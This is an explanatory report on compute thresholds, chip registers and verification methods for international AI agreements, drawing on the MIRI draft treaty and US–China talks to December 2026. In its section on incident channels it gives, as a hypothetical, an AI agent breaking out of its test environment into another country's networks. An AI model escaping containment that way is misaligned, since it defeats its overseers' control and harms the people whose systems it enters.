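# Verifiable reporting in international agreements on AI training and compute

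## Background: limits, reports and checks in an AI agreement

An international agreement to slow or steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could limit the very large computations that produce new AI models or the specialised chips that perform them. It could also require each state to tell the others what it is training and which chips it holds, and to let outsiders check whether those statements are true. No such agreement existed in early December 2026, but there were a handful of draft treaties (including one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a research nonprofit), a technical literature on monitoring computing power, and a long record of reporting duties in naval, nuclear and conventional arms control.

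### Training and how to measure it

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large sets of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. The parameters start out random. The model predicts how a passage of text continues, and an algorithm calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They then adjust the same parameters using worked examples or tasks that a program can score. A *training run* is any computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, so these later rounds also count.

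Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, which many chips can do in parallel. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) therefore connect thousands of chips in a data centre with very fast links, so the chips can keep exchanging partial results, and run them together for weeks or months.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (*FLOP*) it uses. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak rate of about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and an *H100-equivalent* is a unit of computing capacity equal to one such chip. A chip with half that rate counts as half a unit, so a state with a mix of hardware can report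 its total capacity as one figure. The figure is rough because it ignores differences in memory and networking that matter a good deal in practice.

Rate and total are connected by simple multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × share of the peak achieved × seconds

If H100 chips average 40 percent of their peak rate (an assumption, since real runs vary), 100,000 of them need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 need nearly five months. An agreement might therefore count both chips and training runs, because the number of chips limits how much training a state could do in a year, and the size of each run shows how the state used them.

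A *FLOP threshold* is the number of operations at which a rule begins to apply. The rule might be a ban or a duty to file a form.

People worry about what frontier AI models can do, but capabilities are hard to establish, which is a reason to regulate computation instead. Testers can show that a model performs a task, but a failure may only mean that they asked in the wrong way. They also can't determine a model's capabilities simply by reading its parameters. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify directly, and current techniques for studying a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to prove anything about it to another party.

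Compute (the field's shorthand for computing power) is easier to govern. Frontier training requires it, and the Board estimates that the amount needed has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Large clusters of chips occupy buildings, so they are easier to spot than data or algorithms. Suppliers can also withhold chips, which is harder to do with algorithms because anyone who has a copy can make another. Operations per second, memory and connections between devices are all measurable. Few companies are involved in making the chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

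These are good reasons to think that compute can be counted, but they don't establish that a given count corresponds to a given danger. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations tends to produce a more capable model each year. If the compute used in the largest runs also keeps doubling every six months, it will grow tenfold in about twenty months, and a threshold that covers no developers when diplomats sign the treaty could cover many two years later. The Board also notes that developers could evade checks that depend on where the hardware is by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

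### A cap on training runs, taken apart

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that neither will allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP (an illustrative number). This is a *limit*, a duty not to do something.

A second article of the same treaty might impose a *reporting duty*, requiring each state to notify a treaty body thirty days before starting any run above 10^25 FLOP and to file a list of its AI chips twice a year. The reporting threshold is set below the cap so that B learns of A's runs well before they come near 10^26 FLOP. A third article might impose a duty to admit *checks*, requiring each state to let inspectors visit its data centres and compare the chips and operating logs with what the state has filed.

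A state can break the limit, the reporting duty or the duty to admit inspectors while keeping the other two. If State A announces a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP a month ahead and carries it out, it has broken the limit but met the reporting duty. If it hides a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it has stayed under the limit but broken the reporting duty. If it turns inspectors away, it is in breach even if all its runs were under the limit and all its reports were true.

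States could also sign up to one article without the rest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes something close to a register with no cap as a promising model. Developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing power would verify that notification before giving them access. The scheme would at first cover only large runs. It would not limit the size of the models anyone could train, although the Board notes that governments could add a licensing system. The parties would learn who is training frontier models and where. A register may well be easier to agree on than a cap, since no state would have to give up a project.

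An agreement can also set a cap without inspections. A and B promise to stay under 10^26 FLOP, and each relies on its own satellites and intelligence services to judge whether the other is complying. Those might reveal a huge new data centre, but they are much less likely to reveal whether A used the chips inside that month to train one model above the cap or to serve millions of ordinary users. B would know roughly how much computing capacity A had, but little about how A used it.

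Some reports cannot be checked. Suppose A reports that its largest run of the year used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the cap, and B has no access to logs, chips or staff. B would have received the same statement if the true figure had been three times as high. The Board states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight and verification. Such reports still have some value, because a specific false figure, unlike silence, can later be contradicted by a whistleblower or a leaked document. The Board expects that sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and spread, and that any compute-based system would have to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting and audit trails that use cryptography to make tampering hard.

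In practice, the value of an inspection depends heavily on what the state declared beforehand. An inspector can count 40,000 chips in a hall, but without a declared figure to compare with her count, she can't tell whether another 40,000 should be there.

This matters most when an agreement is under strain. A might suspend the cap, meaning that it temporarily stops observing the cap without leaving the treaty. If A's reports stop too, B loses information about A's training just when A's runs are likely to grow.

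### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The United States and China have the two leading AI industries, so any serious limit on training would need both of them. Their talks on AI have been irregular and have produced little. Officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the summits of autumn 2026, called the Lima statement the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By then the two governments had gone about two years without an official dialogue on AI, as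 Xiao (2026) observed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

The new dialogue is part of the trade talks and is led by Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They held a first session during consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the end of Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, printed the two official texts side by side, and they match almost word for word. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it AI. Both texts describe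 the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

Neither text defines an incident. InfoCom, in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the White House gave no date for the channel to open, and that it was still unclear which events would justify using it and what information each side would share. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and non-state actors, including cyber threats, as topics for the two sides to discuss. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that incident notification was one of the most practical places to start. He expected wider cooperation to stay difficult because AI safety is closely tied to competition over chips, computing power and advanced models.

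The incident channel is separate from compute reporting, not a first stage of it. An incident notification concerns something that has gone wrong, such as an AI agent that has broken out of its test environment and into another country's networks. A compute report covers ordinary business, such as the number of chips, the size of a training run and its start date. A state could train a model ten times larger than any before it and have no incident to notify, so long as nothing went wrong. When no message arrives on an incident channel, the other side also can't tell whether nothing happened or somebody chose not to call. A twice-yearly declaration is expected by a set date, so everyone knows if it is late.

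On 10 November, Bessent set out plans for the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he said that they had agreed to set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that he did not say whether the line was working. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

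Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would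 work in practice.

If Bessent described it accurately, the Shenzhen understanding is a limit with no announced report or check. It covers how armed forces use AI, not how large a model anyone may train.

By early December there was little sign of more. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two presidents were about to meet for the fourth time that year and that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, was describing the American aim as "strategic stability". Disagreements inside the US administration had slowed a separate memorandum on preventing accidents between the two militaries, which was still unfinished. It was unclear whether the AI incident channel had opened. During the Shenzhen visit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi planned to work together on "reasonable rules" for AI, according to Nieuws.nl's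 *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

None of the announcements from September or November requires anyone to report training runs or chips, and by early December 2026 states had not agreed among themselves to require it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board does cite rules and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China under which developers must document and report what their systems can do. Those reports go to the developer's own regulators, and no agreement obliges the United States or China to share them with the other.

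## What states would have to report

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives the most detailed answer so far. It contains fifteen articles with numbers, deadlines and commentary, and presents the numbers as guesses that need more study. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, for decades if necessary. The reporting articles are useful even to someone who finds that aim extreme, because a state under a far looser cap would still have to decide what counts as a cluster or a training run.

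States would file their reports with a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day. This body would answer to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both governments, so each would see the other's reports and those of every other reporting state.

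### The thresholds, in chips and days

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A state must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval for them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP require no filing. Further training of a finished model (*post-training*) has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop developers from heavily reworking existing models.

These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in 2026, says about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

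The draft also has a hardware threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university lab owns. The formula for total FLOP shows why Scher and colleagues paired this threshold with 10^22 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 50 percent utilisation, meaning half of that peak, they take 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days, to perform 10^22 operations. At 100 percent utilisation, which nobody achieves in practice, they would take about 7 days.

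Scher and colleagues also give 7.3 days, but they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Under the draft, a state counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its reported total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 50 percent utilisation would reach 10^22 FLOP in under three and a half minutes and the banned 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. Someone with 16 chips would need four years of 16-bit training to break the ban. Over 90 days, the larger cluster could perform nearly 400 times the banned amount, so a list of its chips can show only that far more training is possible than the treaty allows.

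### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to give the technical body a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would have to include the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. States would have to update it at least every 90 days. Companies and universities would declare their clusters to their own government, which would check the declarations against sales records and compile the national register.

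Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building count, but two don't, because the total must be more than 16 H100s. The draft compares different chips by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 gets the same score in 16-bit mode (990 × 16) as in 8-bit mode (1,980 × 8), so a state can't shrink its register by quoting the slower figure.

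A rival could learn a fair amount from such a register. It would show the total capacity and the links between chips. The links suggest what a site is for, because with 2025 methods training needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. A site with 50,000 chips and slow links is probably running models for users. An analyst could also use the serial numbers to compare the register with manufacturers' records, and any chip that left the factory but never appeared in a register would need an explanation.

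Some governments would struggle to file a complete register even in good faith. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the Chinese government would have to find those chips before it could declare them. The draft also allows authorities two years to find the smallest clusters, although Article V requires all clusters to be in the register by day 120. Larger clusters are due to be found sooner, with those above 10,000 H100-equivalents located on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Most chips are in a few very large facilities, so the first register would probably be nearly right about total capacity but quite wrong about the number of small clusters. Negotiators would have to decide whether such honest omissions are violations.

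The draft also requires states to keep every covered cluster in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them into shared facilities and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. The draft bars states from spreading their chips over more sites than others can monitor.

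The closed list of sites makes violations easier to prove. A state that discovered an unlisted hall full of chips in a rival's territory would not have to show what the chips were computing, because the hall's absence from the list would itself be a violation.

### Transfers, breakdowns and scrap

A state's register goes out of date when chips move, so the draft requires at least 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. For an international shipment, the sender and receiver coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and give notice as soon as practicable.

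Broken and surplus chips stay on the books as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise a state could write off 5,000 "faulty" chips, repair them and put them somewhere else. With these rules, each register should follow from the one before:

new stock = old stock + new and received chips − chips sent − chips destroyed

If a state declares 400,000 chips, receives 30,000, ships 10,000 and destroys 5,000 under supervision, its next register should show 415,000. A figure of 405,000 would mean that 10,000 chips had gone missing, and anyone with the paperwork could see this without visiting a data centre. This check only works if the opening figure was right, because chips that a state never declared don't show up as a discrepancy later.

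The draft is less clear about single chips. Read literally, the transfer article covers even a single card mailed to a hobbyist. Under the commentary, however, states would make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and Scher and colleagues chose not to require formal registration of every loose chip. A final text would need a minimum size for notifiable transfers, or the technical body would receive more forms than it could process.

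### A training run, before and during

A state would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, whether a company, a university or the state itself conducts it. The report would have to include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the technical body would read the code and data under supervision, at the facility or through a secure channel, which could expose a developer's most valuable secrets.

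A state has to announce a shipment of chips two weeks ahead, but training runs have no minimum notice period, so it could report one the day before. The run could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility had checked that the code used only methods from an approved list and had both agreed in writing. The report is in effect a licence application, and either government could block the other's run by declining to sign.

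The FLOP estimate is the part of the report that others can use most easily. Suppose a state reports a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 2,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation. According to the formula, the run should take a little over seven days. If it is still going on day 20, the chips will have performed about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, well above the banned level. An outsider who knew only the declared size, chip count and start date would know roughly when to become suspicious.

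Developers usually make changes during a long training run, such as adjusting settings, replacing bad data or going back to an earlier saved copy after a fault. The technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the state would report each one when the developer made it. The draft has no separate procedure for bigger changes, so the developer would presumably have to apply again. The technical body could also demand *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's parameters saved partway through training, and could halt the run if a checkpoint showed worrying abilities.

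A government that discovers an unreported run above the thresholds must report it and stop it, even if one of its own companies is responsible. The run may resume only with the technical body's approval. This provision is sensible because it gives a government an official way to admit that a company has deceived it. Without one, the government would be tempted to say nothing and hope that nobody else had noticed.

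States must estimate the FLOP before a run, but the article oddly does not require them to report the actual total afterwards. The technical body might get that figure from its own monitoring, whose details the draft leaves to an annex. A closing report would take little effort and would show over time which states' estimates were reliable.

### Finished models

The state would hand over the final trained model on request, and the technical body could test it. Other states might receive a summary of the results but would not get access to the model unless its owner agreed. The tests are mainly meant to help the technical body set its thresholds. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP turn out more capable every year, that is evidence that the thresholds are too high.

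The draft doesn't require a list of existing models, although between 50 and 100 of them had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A list wouldn't control these models, since anyone can download many of them, but it would help with one form of cheating. Training a new model may use up to 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit for further training of an old one, so a developer could gain by starting from an old model's parameters and calling the result new. Inspectors would be more likely to notice this if they had a dated list of old models for comparison.

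### Lighter designs

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. In a hypothetical early stage, the United States and China would make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not parameters or algorithms. The two governments would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments. There would be no limit on training yet.

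Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose what they call a conditional treaty. Developers could train above a compute threshold if they passed audits, and governments would pause the work if the risk proved unacceptable. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold.

Much of the reporting in this design would come from cloud companies, which rent out computing power. They would tell a designated authority how much each customer had used, and buyers and sellers of AI chips would report their deals. The authority could then check a developer's report of a training run against its cloud company's report. This works less well for a company that trains in its own data centres, because no cloud company would be reporting on its use.

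*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one scheme in which the largest data centres would send auditors regular, anonymised reports on how heavily they were using their chips. In one version, an auditor's system sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unannounced training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. This helps protect commercial secrets, but it also means that a late answer is only a reason to ask questions, because the chip could be busy with something ordinary.

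In Belfield's scheme, companies first report to their own governments. The governments then agree on common standards and forms, with help from an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The governments' safety institutes share facts such as when a company plans to begin training. Belfield expects the burden to be small because only a few companies carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year.

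Other proposals are simpler but would cover more people. Scholefield and colleagues describe Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposed treaty for a global compute cap, with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP and a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Sixteen H100s at 50 percent utilisation would reach that threshold in a day and a half. A reporting duty at that level would cover many university groups and small companies, and a treaty body would need many more staff to read their reports.

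### Where a government would get the information

Companies own most of the chips, so a government can only declare what domestic law lets it find out. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission could pass these notifications to a treaty body. But the rule gives the Commission no information about smaller runs and doesn't create a register of chips.

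The United States once had reporting rules closer to what a treaty would need. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to Belfield, companies at the time had to tell the federal government about frontier training runs, large data centres, and large foreign computing jobs in data centres that US companies owned. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

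State law fills only part of the gap. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have applied from 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and a year later signed a narrower law, SB 53, with the same threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a state office, but they don't have to announce a training run beforehand or list their chips. The federal government would therefore need new powers before it could file a register like the one in the MIRI draft. Congress did something similar in 1998, when it passed a law to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

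The table converts the thresholds into training time at 50 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Threshold | Where it applies | 16 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil's proposal | 1.5 days | 20 seconds |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft, report and approval | 15 days | 3.4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft, ban on post-training | 146 days | 34 minutes |
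| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft, ban on all training | 4 years | 5.6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 40 years | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | US order of 2023 (revoked), California's SB 53 | 400 years | 23 days |

National reporting rules apply only to training runs well above the compute level at which the MIRI draft would ban them. These rules could support a treaty that caps training at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but for a lower cap, governments would have to collect much more information than they do now.

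### Cases that strain the definitions

The draft clearly counts *reinforcement learning*, the later rounds of training in which a program scores a model's attempts at tasks, as training. But its thresholds apply to each run, and it has no rule for adding runs together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then puts it through five rounds of reinforcement learning at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run is under its limit, yet the model has used 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Inspectors would see all six reports and could refuse to approve the later runs, but they couldn't cite a broken limit. A series of runs each just below 10^22 FLOP would need no reports. The EU and California avoid this problem by counting a model's cumulative training, and a treaty could do the same.

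Splitting a training run across sites is not a legal way around the rules, which count the run's total FLOP wherever the chips are and treat chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But such a cluster could be hard to find. One hundred sites with 16 H100-equivalents each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, if the links between them were good enough. Each site would look exempt, and none would appear in a register. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into training methods that work across scattered hardware.

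When a company rents chips abroad, several states can be responsible for reporting the same training run, or none. A company in State A might train a model in State B, in a data centre that belongs to a firm from State C. Under the draft, each state reports runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so A plainly has to report this one. State B has to register the chips and admit inspectors, but whether it must also report the run depends on whether the data centre's operator is "conducting" it. The safest rule would be for both A and B to report, using a shared reference number so that the run isn't counted twice. If A had not joined the treaty, B's report would be the only one.

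Heavy use of finished models is harder to cover in a reporting requirement. Developers often have one model write text or worked solutions and then train another model on the results. Running the first model changes no parameters, so the draft doesn't count it as training, however much computation it takes. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion words or word fragments. Training a model a tenth of that size on the output takes about 6 × 10^22. The state would report only the operations used for training, although writing the text took more than three times as many.

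Reinforcement learning makes the boundary even harder to draw, because the model generates text as it trains. The operations used to generate that text probably count if they are part of the training run, but probably don't if the developer generates the same text a week earlier and saves it. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on whether a threshold should cover this kind of computation, or even training after the first round. The MIRI draft covers generated data indirectly. States must submit all training data, so inspectors would at least see which text a model had written, and methods of generating data need approval. A treaty that required less detailed reports would need an explicit rule for reporting generated data.

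Military and intelligence facilities get no exemption from the register. The draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, which would include the machines that nuclear-armed states use to simulate their warheads. Checks at sensitive sites could differ, though, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that armed forces may not want any monitoring, and that treating sites differently could look unfair. Scholefield and colleagues also want their treaty to cover military models.

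A state might prefer to declare the total capacity of its military clusters without giving their locations. Other parties could still include that figure in their calculations, but they would not have a complete list of sites. An unlisted data center they found might be one of the military sites already counted in the total, rather than a violation.

### Thresholds that age

All of these reports use the number of operations as a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Critics point out that the link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern. It also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. A training run that nobody has to report could then produce a model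 that the draft bans today.

Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The usual reply is that states can revise the threshold. Alternatives such as the quality of the training data or the design of the model are harder to measure. The EU AI Act, the 2023 US order and the vetoed California bill all made a public body responsible for updating the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, think revisions may be needed every couple of months, far more often than Miotti and Wasil's yearly meeting.

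Belfield expects the threshold to rise as everyone's training runs grow, so that it keeps catching only the few largest systems. For MIRI's purposes it would have to fall, because training an equally dangerous system takes less computation each year. Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different treaties. Raising the threshold keeps the number of reports small, but systems that match earlier frontier models will become unregulated. Those systems stay covered if the threshold falls, though more and more people would have to be included.

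Lowering the hardware threshold also stops working eventually. If it fell threefold each year, it would go from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the register would cover ordinary home machines in roughly three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They propose slowing progress in training methods by restricting research on them, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. A treaty without such restrictions would be useful only for a limited time, and its drafters should probably say so.

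Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which the previous threshold returns if either the United States or China objects.

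## How reports could be checked

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked states' declarations of their nuclear material and the plants that held it. They visited those plants, measured the material and compared the results with the declarations. Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, went through these inspections for years without much trouble. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA staff visited regularly.

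Safeguards experts check whether a declaration is *correct*, meaning that what it states is true, and *complete*, meaning that it leaves out nothing it should include. Iraq's declaration had looked correct but was badly incomplete. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement meant to deal with incomplete declarations. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make centrifuge parts. It must also admit inspectors at short notice, usually 24 hours, to places where it has declared no nuclear material, and they may test the dust there for traces of uranium.

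The same AI chips can train a permitted model or a banned one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential design for checking AI training, compared them to centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore divide the inspectors' work much as the IAEA does. Inspectors have to establish that the declared uses of chips are what the state claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

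The methods differ because an inspector can use random sampling to check the items on a list, but not to find items missing from it.

### One check, from log to rerun

Suppose a company in State A trains a model for 60 days, and State A reports that the run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. State B wants to know whether the report is true, but State A doesn't want State B to see the model. Most of the technical proposals would handle this roughly the same way.

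As the company trains a model, it keeps a detailed record, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the training data, the settings and copies of the model's parameters saved during training. For example, the company might divide its record into 10,000 segments, each covering about nine minutes of training. Each segment would hold the parameters at the start, the code and data the chips used, and the parameters at the end.

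To commit to the record, the company next runs each segment through a *cryptographic hash function*, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The company sends the inspectors only these strings, called hashes. All 10,000 take up 320 kilobytes and reveal nothing useful about the model, but the company can't rewrite a segment afterwards without changing its hash.

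The inspectors choose which segments to examine only after this step, and at random, because a company that knew the choice in advance could make those segments perfect and falsify the others.

Finally, the company brings the chosen segments to a computing facility that both sides trust. The facility hashes each segment again to confirm that it is the one the company committed to. It then loads the starting parameters, repeats the nine minutes of training and compares the resulting parameters with those recorded at the end of the segment. The inspectors learn only whether the two match. Since the end of one segment is the start of the next, the hashed copies should also form an unbroken chain from the first random parameters to the finished model.

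The two results may differ slightly even if the company is honest, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that a finished model already gives bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests are all the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes this possible at scale, supposedly with little loss of speed. Where exact repetition isn't possible, the facility has to accept small differences, which leaves a dishonest company a little room to cheat.

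The trusted facility is probably the hardest part to obtain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls computing infrastructure that rival states both trust "a tall order". Rerunning 300 of the 10,000 segments means repeating 3 percent of the training, or 1.5 × 10^24 operations, which would take 1,000 H100s about five weeks at 50 percent utilisation. Shorter segments would reduce the computation but require more saved copies of the model, one for each segment. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so even 10,000 copies fill 20,000 terabytes.

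### How many segments to check

Let f be the share of segments that are false and n the number that the inspectors check. One random check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

probability of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the segments are false and the inspectors check 300, the probability that they find at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only one segment in a thousand is false, the probability with 300 checks is just 26 percent. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise this to 96 percent. In general, inspectors need about 3/f checks for 95 percent confidence, where f is the fraction of segments that are false.

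The formula does not include the total number of segments, so three hundred checks are as informative about ten million segments as about ten thousand. Sampling can therefore work even for a very large data centre.

How small f might be depends on the treaty's limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 50 percent utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would be 6.4 percent of that work, and about 45 random checks over the year would probably expose it. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, would be only 0.064 percent and would take about 4,700 checks to find. That is about 13 a day, so even a low limit doesn't make the sampling itself impractical.

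The formula depends on several assumptions, and a negotiator should probably worry more about these than about n. One is that the company can't predict or influence which segments are chosen. Another is that a rerun always detects a false segment. If it detects only half of them, the 95 percent in the first example falls to 78 percent. The formula also assumes that the record includes all the work, because inspectors can't draw a segment that the company never wrote down.

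It also leaves out false alarms. If an honest segment fails its rerun one time in a thousand because of a hardware fault or a software bug, an honest company has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya treats this as a serious problem, because the agreement will soon collapse if B calls every mismatch a violation, and detection loses much of its deterrent effect if A can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agreeing on a procedure in which A discloses more and more until the two sides can tell an error from a deception.

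A 95 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating, even though it falls short of proof. Shavit and Cankaya both assume a *covert adversary*, a state that would like to cheat but only if it can still appear compliant. A single detection would expose such a state, so it has to evade inspectors every time. This reasoning doesn't apply to a state that no longer cares about appearing compliant.

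### Evidence that the operator does not write

Because the company writes the record itself, it could in principle hand over a flawless record that has little to do with what its chips were doing. Inspectors need something that ties the record to the hardware. In Shavit's design, the chips' built-in software provides this by occasionally saving a snapshot of the parameters in memory. Inspectors later retrieve snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the company must produce the transcript that explains each one.

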